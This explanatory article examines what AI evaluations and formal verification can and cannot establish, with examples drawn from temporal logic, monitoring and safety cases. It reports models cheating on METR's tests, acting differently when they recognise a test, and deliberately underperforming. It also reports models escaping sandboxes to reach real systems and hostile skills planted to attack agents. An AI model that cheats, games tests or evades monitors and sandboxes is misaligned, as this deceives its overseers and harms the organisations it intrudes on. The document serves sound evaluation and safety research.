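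An evaluation can also compare paired runs. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant refuses the same requests when the user claims to be a doctor. She includes each request twice, with and without the claim, and labels the two versions as a pair. A custom metric receives the marks for all samples together, so it can count the pairs whose marks differ. Separate averages for the two versions could hide a difference, because the assistant might refuse 50 of 100 requests in both but not the same 50. Since a model's outputs are partly random, the evaluator also has to run each version several times to learn which differences are due to chance.

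So Inspect can express a comparison like R4, but doesn't make one by default. Extra code cannot extend a run beyond its end or supply runs from an environment the evaluator did not build.

### An agent that must eventually return control

Suppose an agent takes control of a company's server to repair it and must eventually return control to the engineers. This has the same form as R2:

□ (agent in control ⇒ ◇ engineers in control)

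No finite run can refute the requirement that an agent eventually returns control. In practice, evaluators limit a run's time, messages, cost or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) because an agent can get stuck. AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that Inspect still scores runs that reach a limit, nearly always as incorrect. The evaluation therefore checks whether the agent returns control within the limit, which is a deadline like R3.

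The token limit can greatly affect what an agent can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested agents with budgets of different sizes. About 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity set took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve. When one recent model's budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the tasks it could complete 80% of the time went from those that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes to those that would take about 4 hours. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

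Here, though, the limit should depend on when the engineers need their server back, so a larger budget would not be the right response. Inspect also takes control away from the agent by ending the run at the limit, so the evaluation does not show whether the agent would have returned control itself. A deployed agent may have no such limit.

A model checker could find an endless violation of R2 because a state repeated. An agent's state includes the text it has read and written so far, which normally grows at every step, so the state may never repeat. Randomness can also make "eventually" too easy to satisfy. If the agent has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of returning control at each step, it will eventually return control with probability one, but it might take a billion steps.

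### Behavior too rare for the test set

Suppose an assistant reveals private data in one conversation in a million and has ten million conversations a day. It would leak data about ten times a day, but an evaluation of 1,000 conversations would have only a 0.1% chance of including a leak. If the evaluation finds none, the rule of three supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the leak rate, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

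*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate. The method estimates the probability that the model responds to each query in the test set with the unwanted behavior. That probability can be far too low for the behavior to appear in a single answer. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so an evaluator can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without the model having to generate it.

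They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. In their model, its logarithm shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase. These invented figures follow the pattern:

| Queries | Highest probability among them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

An evaluator who asked each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But the evaluator could predict from the first two rows that a set of 100,000 queries would include one that fails about one in every ten times it is asked. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had evaluated.

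The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries and that the pattern continues. Neither assumption is safe if some users deliberately try to make the model fail. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because the probability of a whole run depends on how websites, programs and people respond.

### How the scoring rule changed a result

Running an evaluation more times cannot settle a disagreement about its scoring rule. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

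As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World reports what happened to the estimate under each of three rules:

| How the rule treats cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours |
| discards the run | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
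| as success | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, because the evaluation involved confidential information.)

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Discarding runs also removed METR's data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

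The rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the agent does the job by permitted means, which is what a customer wants to know. None of the rules shows what the agent could have done without cheating, because a run in which it cheated does not establish that.

### Acting the same whether or not it is a test

A developer may require that a model act the same whether or not someone is testing it. This is a hyperproperty, like R4. Because outputs are random, the requirement concerns probabilities. For every situation and every action,

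P(action | situation, test) = P(action | situation, real use).

An evaluator can run each task twice, once with a sentence saying that it is a test and once without, and use Inspect to compare the pairs. Because both runs are tests, the comparison can show the effect of what the model is told about the situation, but not the difference between testing and real use.

This is mainly a problem if models can recognize tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and real use. Given one sample from an evaluation and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that models could tell the difference even without explicit markers. Newer models have since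 replaced those in the 2025 study, so its figures may not describe current ones. Recognizing a test also doesn't mean a model behaves differently in it.

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026), Santos-Grueiro proves that tests cannot always rule out such a difference. A policy gives the probability of each action, given the conversation so far and any clues that it is a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

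1. The evaluator observes the model in only finitely many situations.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on the clues.
3. Two of these policies act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no such test can be used to determine which of the two policies a model has. The probability of a record depends on the evaluator's inputs and the model's actions, which have the same probabilities under both policies in the tested situations. Any set of records is therefore as likely under one policy as under the other.

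The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. The same argument applies to the lock with the faulty overtaking rule, which behaves exactly like the original lock in any test that stops before A overtakes B ten times. A longer test can expose the faulty lock, but a model that recognizes tests may behave well in the longer test too. Santos-Grueiro does not claim a universal impossibility, and the theorem would not apply if a model's training ruled out the second policy. The proof cannot establish whether training does this.

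One example is an agent that crosses a grid with squares of deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround a bridge, but in real use only half the layouts have them. The agent takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't, so it passes every test. Testing layouts without guardrails would quickly reveal the problem, but testers would first have to suspect that the guardrails matter.

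Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly indicates an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent is only implied. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident.

The clues do limit how far behavior can differ. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand,

V ≤ √(2I),

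where V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action and I measures how much the clues reveal about whether it is a test. In the grid, the guardrails give I ≈ 0.22, so V can be at most 0.66. The actual difference is 0.5, because the agent never takes the shortcut in tests and takes it in half the layouts in real use.

The formula gives evaluators a reason to make tests realistic, but it helps little with rare and serious harm. To guarantee that the probability of a harmful action is at most one in a million higher in real use, *I* would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹³. It would be very hard to show that a test reveals so little.

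### Showing that a model lacks an ability

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to show that it cannot do something dangerous. A single run in which the model succeeds refutes this claim, but no finite number of failed runs confirms it, since another prompt or a larger budget might have worked.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that even testing every input would not be enough, because a model can hide which inputs it can tell apart. For example, a model that cannot distinguish two drugs must give the same answer to questions that differ only in the drug, and an evaluator who can distinguish the drugs will notice. But a model that can distinguish them can answer exactly as the weaker model would.

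Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can distinguish, but not an upper bound. Mahran concludes that any argument that a model can't do something has to assume the model cooperated if the argument relies on behavioral tests alone.

The theory also makes assumptions that favor the model. It assumes that the model can work out how a weaker one would answer, which may be difficult if the imitation has to be exact. It also assumes that the model keeps no memory between tests, and it treats the random numbers used to generate each answer as part of the input.

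### Words without an agreed definition

Engineers could formalize R1 because "holding the lock" has an exact meaning in the model, but "harmful" has no such meaning. An explanation of how a poison works might help a doctor or a murderer, and the record of the run often doesn't show which of them asked or what happened afterwards.

In an evaluation, the grader and its instructions serve as a working definition of the requirement. AISI describes the grader as part of the measuring instrument. Mahran cites research in which changing the grader changed the result even though the answers stayed the same. Mahran also cites a finding that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

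An evaluator can use several graders and have Inspect calculate how much they agree beyond chance. High agreement shows that the graders use "harmful" in much the same way, but not that the people affected would use it that way. A majority can share the same mistake, as Dai and colleagues found with specifications.

Researchers can sometimes give a vague word an exact meaning, as Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) do for "explainable" in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*. In their example, a recruiter secretly chooses a preferred job background and gender for each round, and an applicant who matches both gets an offer. One version of their requirement is that any applicant who gets no offer knows of other attributes that would have led to one.

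Two hiring systems can make the same decisions even though only one meets the requirement. That system reveals the recruiter's preferences after the decision, while the other keeps them hidden. A tool can automatically check whether any model with finitely many states meets the requirement.

However, the system that passes still rejects people because of their gender, even though it tells them that this is the reason. Finkbeiner and Siber acknowledge that there is no universally correct definition of explainability, and theirs isn't meant to cover fairness. A developer who wants a fair system has to state that requirement separately, and people also disagree about what "fair" means.

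### Tests with a false environment assumption

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the instructions in Anthropic's cases described a simulated environment without internet access. But the models did have internet access, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment.

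The false assumption mattered because breaking into a simulated computer may be what the task requires, while breaking into a real one is an intrusion. A scorer that checks only whether the model found a hidden password would give the same mark in both cases.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. It began this review after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the original scores had not revealed the problem. Evaluators could look for such misconfigurations by trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment before each evaluation, much as engineers use a trap property to make a model checker search for a situation that should be impossible. This check would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, because its models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability.

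### No written model to search

A model checker needs a written model like the lock's, and nobody writes one for a trained AI model. The AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a formal object that determines the probability of each next token. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and nothing in the weights identifies an internal state as "honest" or "in control". The weights also don't include the people and programs that an agent deals with.

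Developers cannot interpret a model's internal mechanisms, so they mostly have to observe what it does (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

One assumption is that testers can group possible behaviors well enough for a sample to represent them all. The lock's model has a single state in which A holds the lock and B waits, so checking it once covers every such moment. A language model, however, can give different answers to two prompts that mean the same thing. Another assumption is that evidence stays current. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently next week, even without an announced change.

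Randomness makes an AI agent's failures harder to study. An engineer can replay a model checker's counterexample, but an agent may not fail again when it gets the same prompt, so evaluators have to estimate how often it fails. Small error rates also add up over a long run. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a run of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of containing no errors.

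The steps in an agent's run usually aren't independent, because each output becomes part of the next input. An agent may correct an early mistake or build on it for the rest of the run. Testing single steps cannot show which is more common, so evaluators have to test whole runs, which is slower and more expensive.

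## What has been proposed for AI requirements that evaluations cannot check

Nobody can search a trained AI model the way a model checker searches the lock's eight states, and test runs don't show what happens outside the test. Some researchers therefore want to prove that the whole system around the AI model meets a specification. Others propose checking each run against formal rules as it happens. AI companies have mostly used written arguments that state their evidence and assumptions.

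### Proving that a system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author is David Dalrymple, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee needs three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to what it does;
- a safety specification, which states in terms of the world model what must or must not happen;
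- a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification in that world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check rules about inputs and outputs, such as "never print this password", but most people care about what happens after the output. "Safety" has a broader meaning here than Alpern and Schneider's, since a specification may include probabilities and even hyperproperties. All five of the lock's requirements would count as safety requirements in this sense.

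Suppose a neural network picks which waiting client gets the lock next, and ordinary code carries out that choice only if nobody holds the lock. The world model consists of the two clients. The earlier search of eight states already proves R1 for any network, because the code's guard doesn't depend on the network. But a network that always picks A over B can starve B, so a proof of R2 would need either a fact about the network or extra code that sometimes overrules it.

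The guarantee may be weaker than a proof. It may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact if the computer runs for long enough. Like R2, this last kind of guarantee sets no deadline, so the estimate may still be far off when somebody relies on it.

World models also vary in strength. The weakest the proposal lists is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Causal models that experts have audited are stronger, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics are stronger still. The proposal recommends modeling people the way the lock's model treats its clients, by allowing a set of possible actions without predicting which one they will take. The verifier must then check every action in the set. A larger set is more likely to include what people really do, but it leaves fewer requirements that anyone can prove.

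A proof can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification that holds in the model holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over a thousand steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is valid for either value, so ε has to be established separately.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

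Engineers already have tools that prove facts about a network by itself. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative result with 0. Here is a tiny one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to calculate the range of each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which doesn't settle the question. This bound is too high because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. A verifier can account for this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y equals h₂, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim for infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do because it checks only finitely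 many.

Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to skip most of these cases and verified networks of that size. The networks had five inputs and came from a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property they checked was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

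Tools have since handled much larger networks. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights in 2022. The usual property for a classifier is local robustness. For a picture x and a small number δ, it requires that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ within δ of x.

This covers only pictures almost identical to an existing one, and it doesn't require the original label to be right. Engineers would prefer to prove that the classifier recognizes every pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for which pictures contain pedestrians, and a faster verifier would not provide one.

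### Can anyone validate the world model?

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof of this kind is only about a model of the world. The threats that worry people most involve living cells and whole societies, which he thought were too complex to model well enough. Someone would also have to inspect the physical machine to know it matches the one in the proof.

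The specification is just as hard to validate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes this for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a capable system starts to optimize that number, perhaps by discouraging people from complaining.

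One of the proposal's replies to doubts about the world model is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but explicit assumptions can still be false. Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. However, a verifier cannot use a model hidden inside an AI system, and the proposal itself expresses doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and readable.

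A more convincing reply is to start with narrow tasks. The proposal suggests DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. It also adopts an idea from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, which is to specify the whole system when a component cannot be specified. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit anyone, even though they can't define "looks like a pedestrian", and then check the car in a model where its camera may make mistakes.

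For the synthesizer, a proof could show that the software rejects every order that matches a list of dangerous sequences. It would not show that the list is complete, or that a customer couldn't order harmless-looking fragments and join them later. Biologists can at least review such a list, which makes it far easier to validate than a definition of "harmful". Narrow domains therefore answer the objection for machines with a fixed job and few possible outputs, but not for a general-purpose assistant.

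Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple directed. The programme's planned applications, such as energy networks, were also limited domains where engineers already have mathematical models.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

If a program can observe a run, it can check a rule about that single run without a model of the world. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAS-Eval, an evaluator that works this way. Agents act by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a script. RAS-Eval treats each call and each result as an event and checks the sequence against rules written in temporal logic.

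In their example, an agent that is editing a document runs a third-party script called `audit.py`. The script does its advertised job but also creates a directory, `/tmp/harness/`, that nobody authorized. A later cleanup step deletes it. The rule is

□ ¬(/tmp/harness/ exists).

RAS-Eval checks it in four steps:

1. While the agent works, hooks in the surrounding software record each event and check whether the directory exists.
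2. For each basic statement in the rule, a program lists the moments at which it is true.
3. The program builds a model that has only one run. The run passes through these moments in order and then repeats the last one forever.
4. A model checker called nuXmv evaluates the rule on that run.

| Moment | Event | Directory exists? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | no |
| 1 | the agent calls `audit.py` | no |
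| 2 | `audit.py` returns | yes |
| 3 | the agent calls the cleanup | yes |
| 4 | the cleanup returns | no |
| 5 | end of the run, repeated forever | no |

The rule fails at moment 2. Someone who checked only the log and the final files would have found nothing wrong. But RAS-Eval checks the files only when a tool call starts or ends, so a script that deleted the directory before returning would pass.

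Although RAS-Eval uses a model checker, the model has only one run, so there is nothing to search. It can decide the following about the run it recorded:

| Form of requirement | Example | Can RAS-Eval decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1, never | the agent never opens the password file | yes |
| R2, eventually | the agent returns control | only as "by the end of the run" |
| R3, deadline | it returns control within ten minutes | only with a command that reads a clock |
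| R4, comparison | it treats two users alike | no, this takes at least two runs |
| R5, frequency | it leaks data in fewer than one run in a million | no, this takes very many runs |

Repeating the last moment of a recorded run turns the monitor's "undecided" into a yes or no. This is reasonable if the agent has finished its task, but if a time limit stopped it, the verdict on an "eventually" rule depends on the limit. Some rules, such as the requirement that an agent keep checking for new instructions, □◇(the agent checks), can never pass because no events follow the end of the recording.

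### Rules compared with AI judges

Many evaluators have another AI model judge the run. Fu and colleagues tested two such judges, one that read the records and one that could also explore the restored files. They altered the records in four ways that left the agent's actions unchanged, for example by adding a sentence in which the agent claimed to have worked securely. At least one alteration changed the first judge's security verdict in 25.4% of runs and the second's in 40.9%. RAS-Eval's verdicts never changed, because its rules don't depend on the agent's prose. The result shows that these verdicts are stable but doesn't establish whether they are right.

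A comparison with AgentDojo, an older benchmark with human-written checks, is better evidence of that. RAS-Eval's verdicts, based on rules that an AI agent wrote, agreed with AgentDojo's in 95.2% of cases on security and 84.5% on whether the tested agent had completed its task. Completion is harder to specify because there are often several acceptable ways to do a task. For their own benchmark, Fu and colleagues revised 128 of the 956 generated completion rules, mostly because they were too strict.

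One group of attacks hid malicious code in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can download. RAS-Eval found that 94.5% of these attacks succeeded when it watched the files throughout the run, but only 20% when it used just the final state. These figures probably make the rules look somewhat better at detecting attacks than they are, because the program that generated the attacks kept revising each one until it broke a rule or the program ran out of attempts. An attack whose effects no rule described would not have counted as a success.

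The main objection to the method is that a rule covers only what somebody thought to forbid. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that other benchmarks, too, can check only predefined goals. Their rules do have the advantage that people can read them and need to correct a mistake only once. This is a good argument for using rules in tests, but a company that relies on rules to protect a running agent still has to worry about harm nobody listed.

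### Stopping the agent before it acts

Evaluators use RAS-Eval's rules to check what an agent did, whereas AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, enforces rules while the agent runs. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. AgentSpec can enforce R1 by blocking the step that would break it, but blocking cannot enforce R2 because it doesn't make an agent return control.

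Fu and colleagues tested another tool of this type, ClawGuard, which blocks tool calls that break its rules. With one agent, it reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in skills from 94.5% to 54%, but it also lowered the agent's task completion from 87% to 79%. Attacks using malicious code inside the tools themselves all succeeded with or without ClawGuard, because the calls looked harmless and the harm happened after ClawGuard had allowed them. An informal defense, in which an AI model read the tools' code beforehand and repaired anything suspicious, reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

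A safety shield goes further by listing the actions that are currently safe and letting an AI system choose only from those. In 2024, Fabian Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel built one with ProB, the animator from the first view. ProB shows a person which steps are possible, and here it gives the list to an AI system that drives a simulated car on a highway. In *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, Vu (2025) reports that safety improved when the shield used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017. The simulations also helped find weaknesses in the shield.

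The rule for following another car shows what such a shield takes for granted. The gap must be at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c,

where v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. During the reaction time ρ, the car behind may still accelerate at a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at c at most. Suppose that both travel at 30 metres a second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be 103 metres. But if the car in front hits a stationary truck and stops at once, the last term disappears and the car behind needs 159 metres. The shield would have approved a gap that was too short, because someone assumed that cars stop only by braking.

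A shield can also reach a point where no safe action is available, much as the lock with the mistaken guards reached a point where it could take no step. The shield's designers therefore have to show that every safe action leaves at least one safe action to follow it.

### Writing down the argument

Other industries with dangerous machines use safety cases rather than waiting for a complete proof. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI models and proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The simplest argument is that the model isn't capable of serious harm. Once a model is capable of it, developers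 have to base their argument on their safeguards.

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of arguments that an AI system is safe. Its researchers thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible. They aimed instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that supports an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts such a limit as a guarantee, but calls for a verifier to derive it from a world model.

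In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart identified a gap in the simplest argument, which depends on an upper bound on what a model can do. They hold that evaluations establish only lower bounds, because a model that failed a task might have succeeded with another prompt or a larger budget.

A developer can respond by adding an assumption to the safety case, for example that nobody will get much better results from the model than the evaluators did. Evaluators can test this by training the model on the dangerous task, giving it better tools and increasing its budget until the results stop improving. Reaching that point makes the assumption more plausible, but it would still be wrong if the model had deliberately performed badly or if someone later found a better method.

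The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those responsible had already assumed the aircraft was safe, treated the document as a formality, and left many of the listed hazards unresolved. Defenders of the method can reply that the written record made these gaps visible, but that only helps if someone independent reads it before an accident.

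### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually concern a finished system, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still training it, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, therefore proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

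The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarizes the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize tests, and attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments where models train) to find weaknesses. A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm. Developers should also store agents' records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

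Consider a safety case for the claim that a training run will not affect anyone else's computers. Harm requires an agent to try, to get out of the sandbox and to escape the monitor. If each has a probability of 1 in 100 and they are independent, the probability of all three is one in a million. But an agent clever enough to get out may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the agents that get out, the probability rises to 1 in 20,000. The independence of the safeguards is therefore an assumption too, and it belongs in the list:

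| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no way out | people and AI models attack it and fail | flaws that none of them found |
| The monitor notices attempts | planted attempts, and the share it catches | attempts unlike the planted ones |
| The run stops in time | drills that measure the delay | an attack faster than those in the drills |
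| The records are complete | unalterable storage, compared with separate network logs | events that neither recorded |
| The safeguards fail independently | attacks on all of them at once | combinations that nobody tried |
| The agent rarely tries | its behavior and written reasoning in tests | whether it acts the same outside tests |

Some of these are ordinary engineering questions. If a monitor catches all 300 planted attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share it misses, as long as real attempts resemble the planted ones. Engineers can measure the delay before a run stops, or analyse the code to bound it.

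Evidence can also count against an assumption. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after tightening its security and cutting off internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One vulnerability that leads out of the sandbox is enough to refute the first assumption in the table, and fixing the known vulnerabilities restores that assumption only until someone finds another way out.

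The last assumption is the hardest to support, because it has the same form as R4 and tests can't supply the runs needed for the comparison. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training. The company plans to rely more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system as a model gains wider access. A model that employees and customers use for practical work can't stay sealed off, so a safety case for deployment has to rest more on the agent rarely trying.
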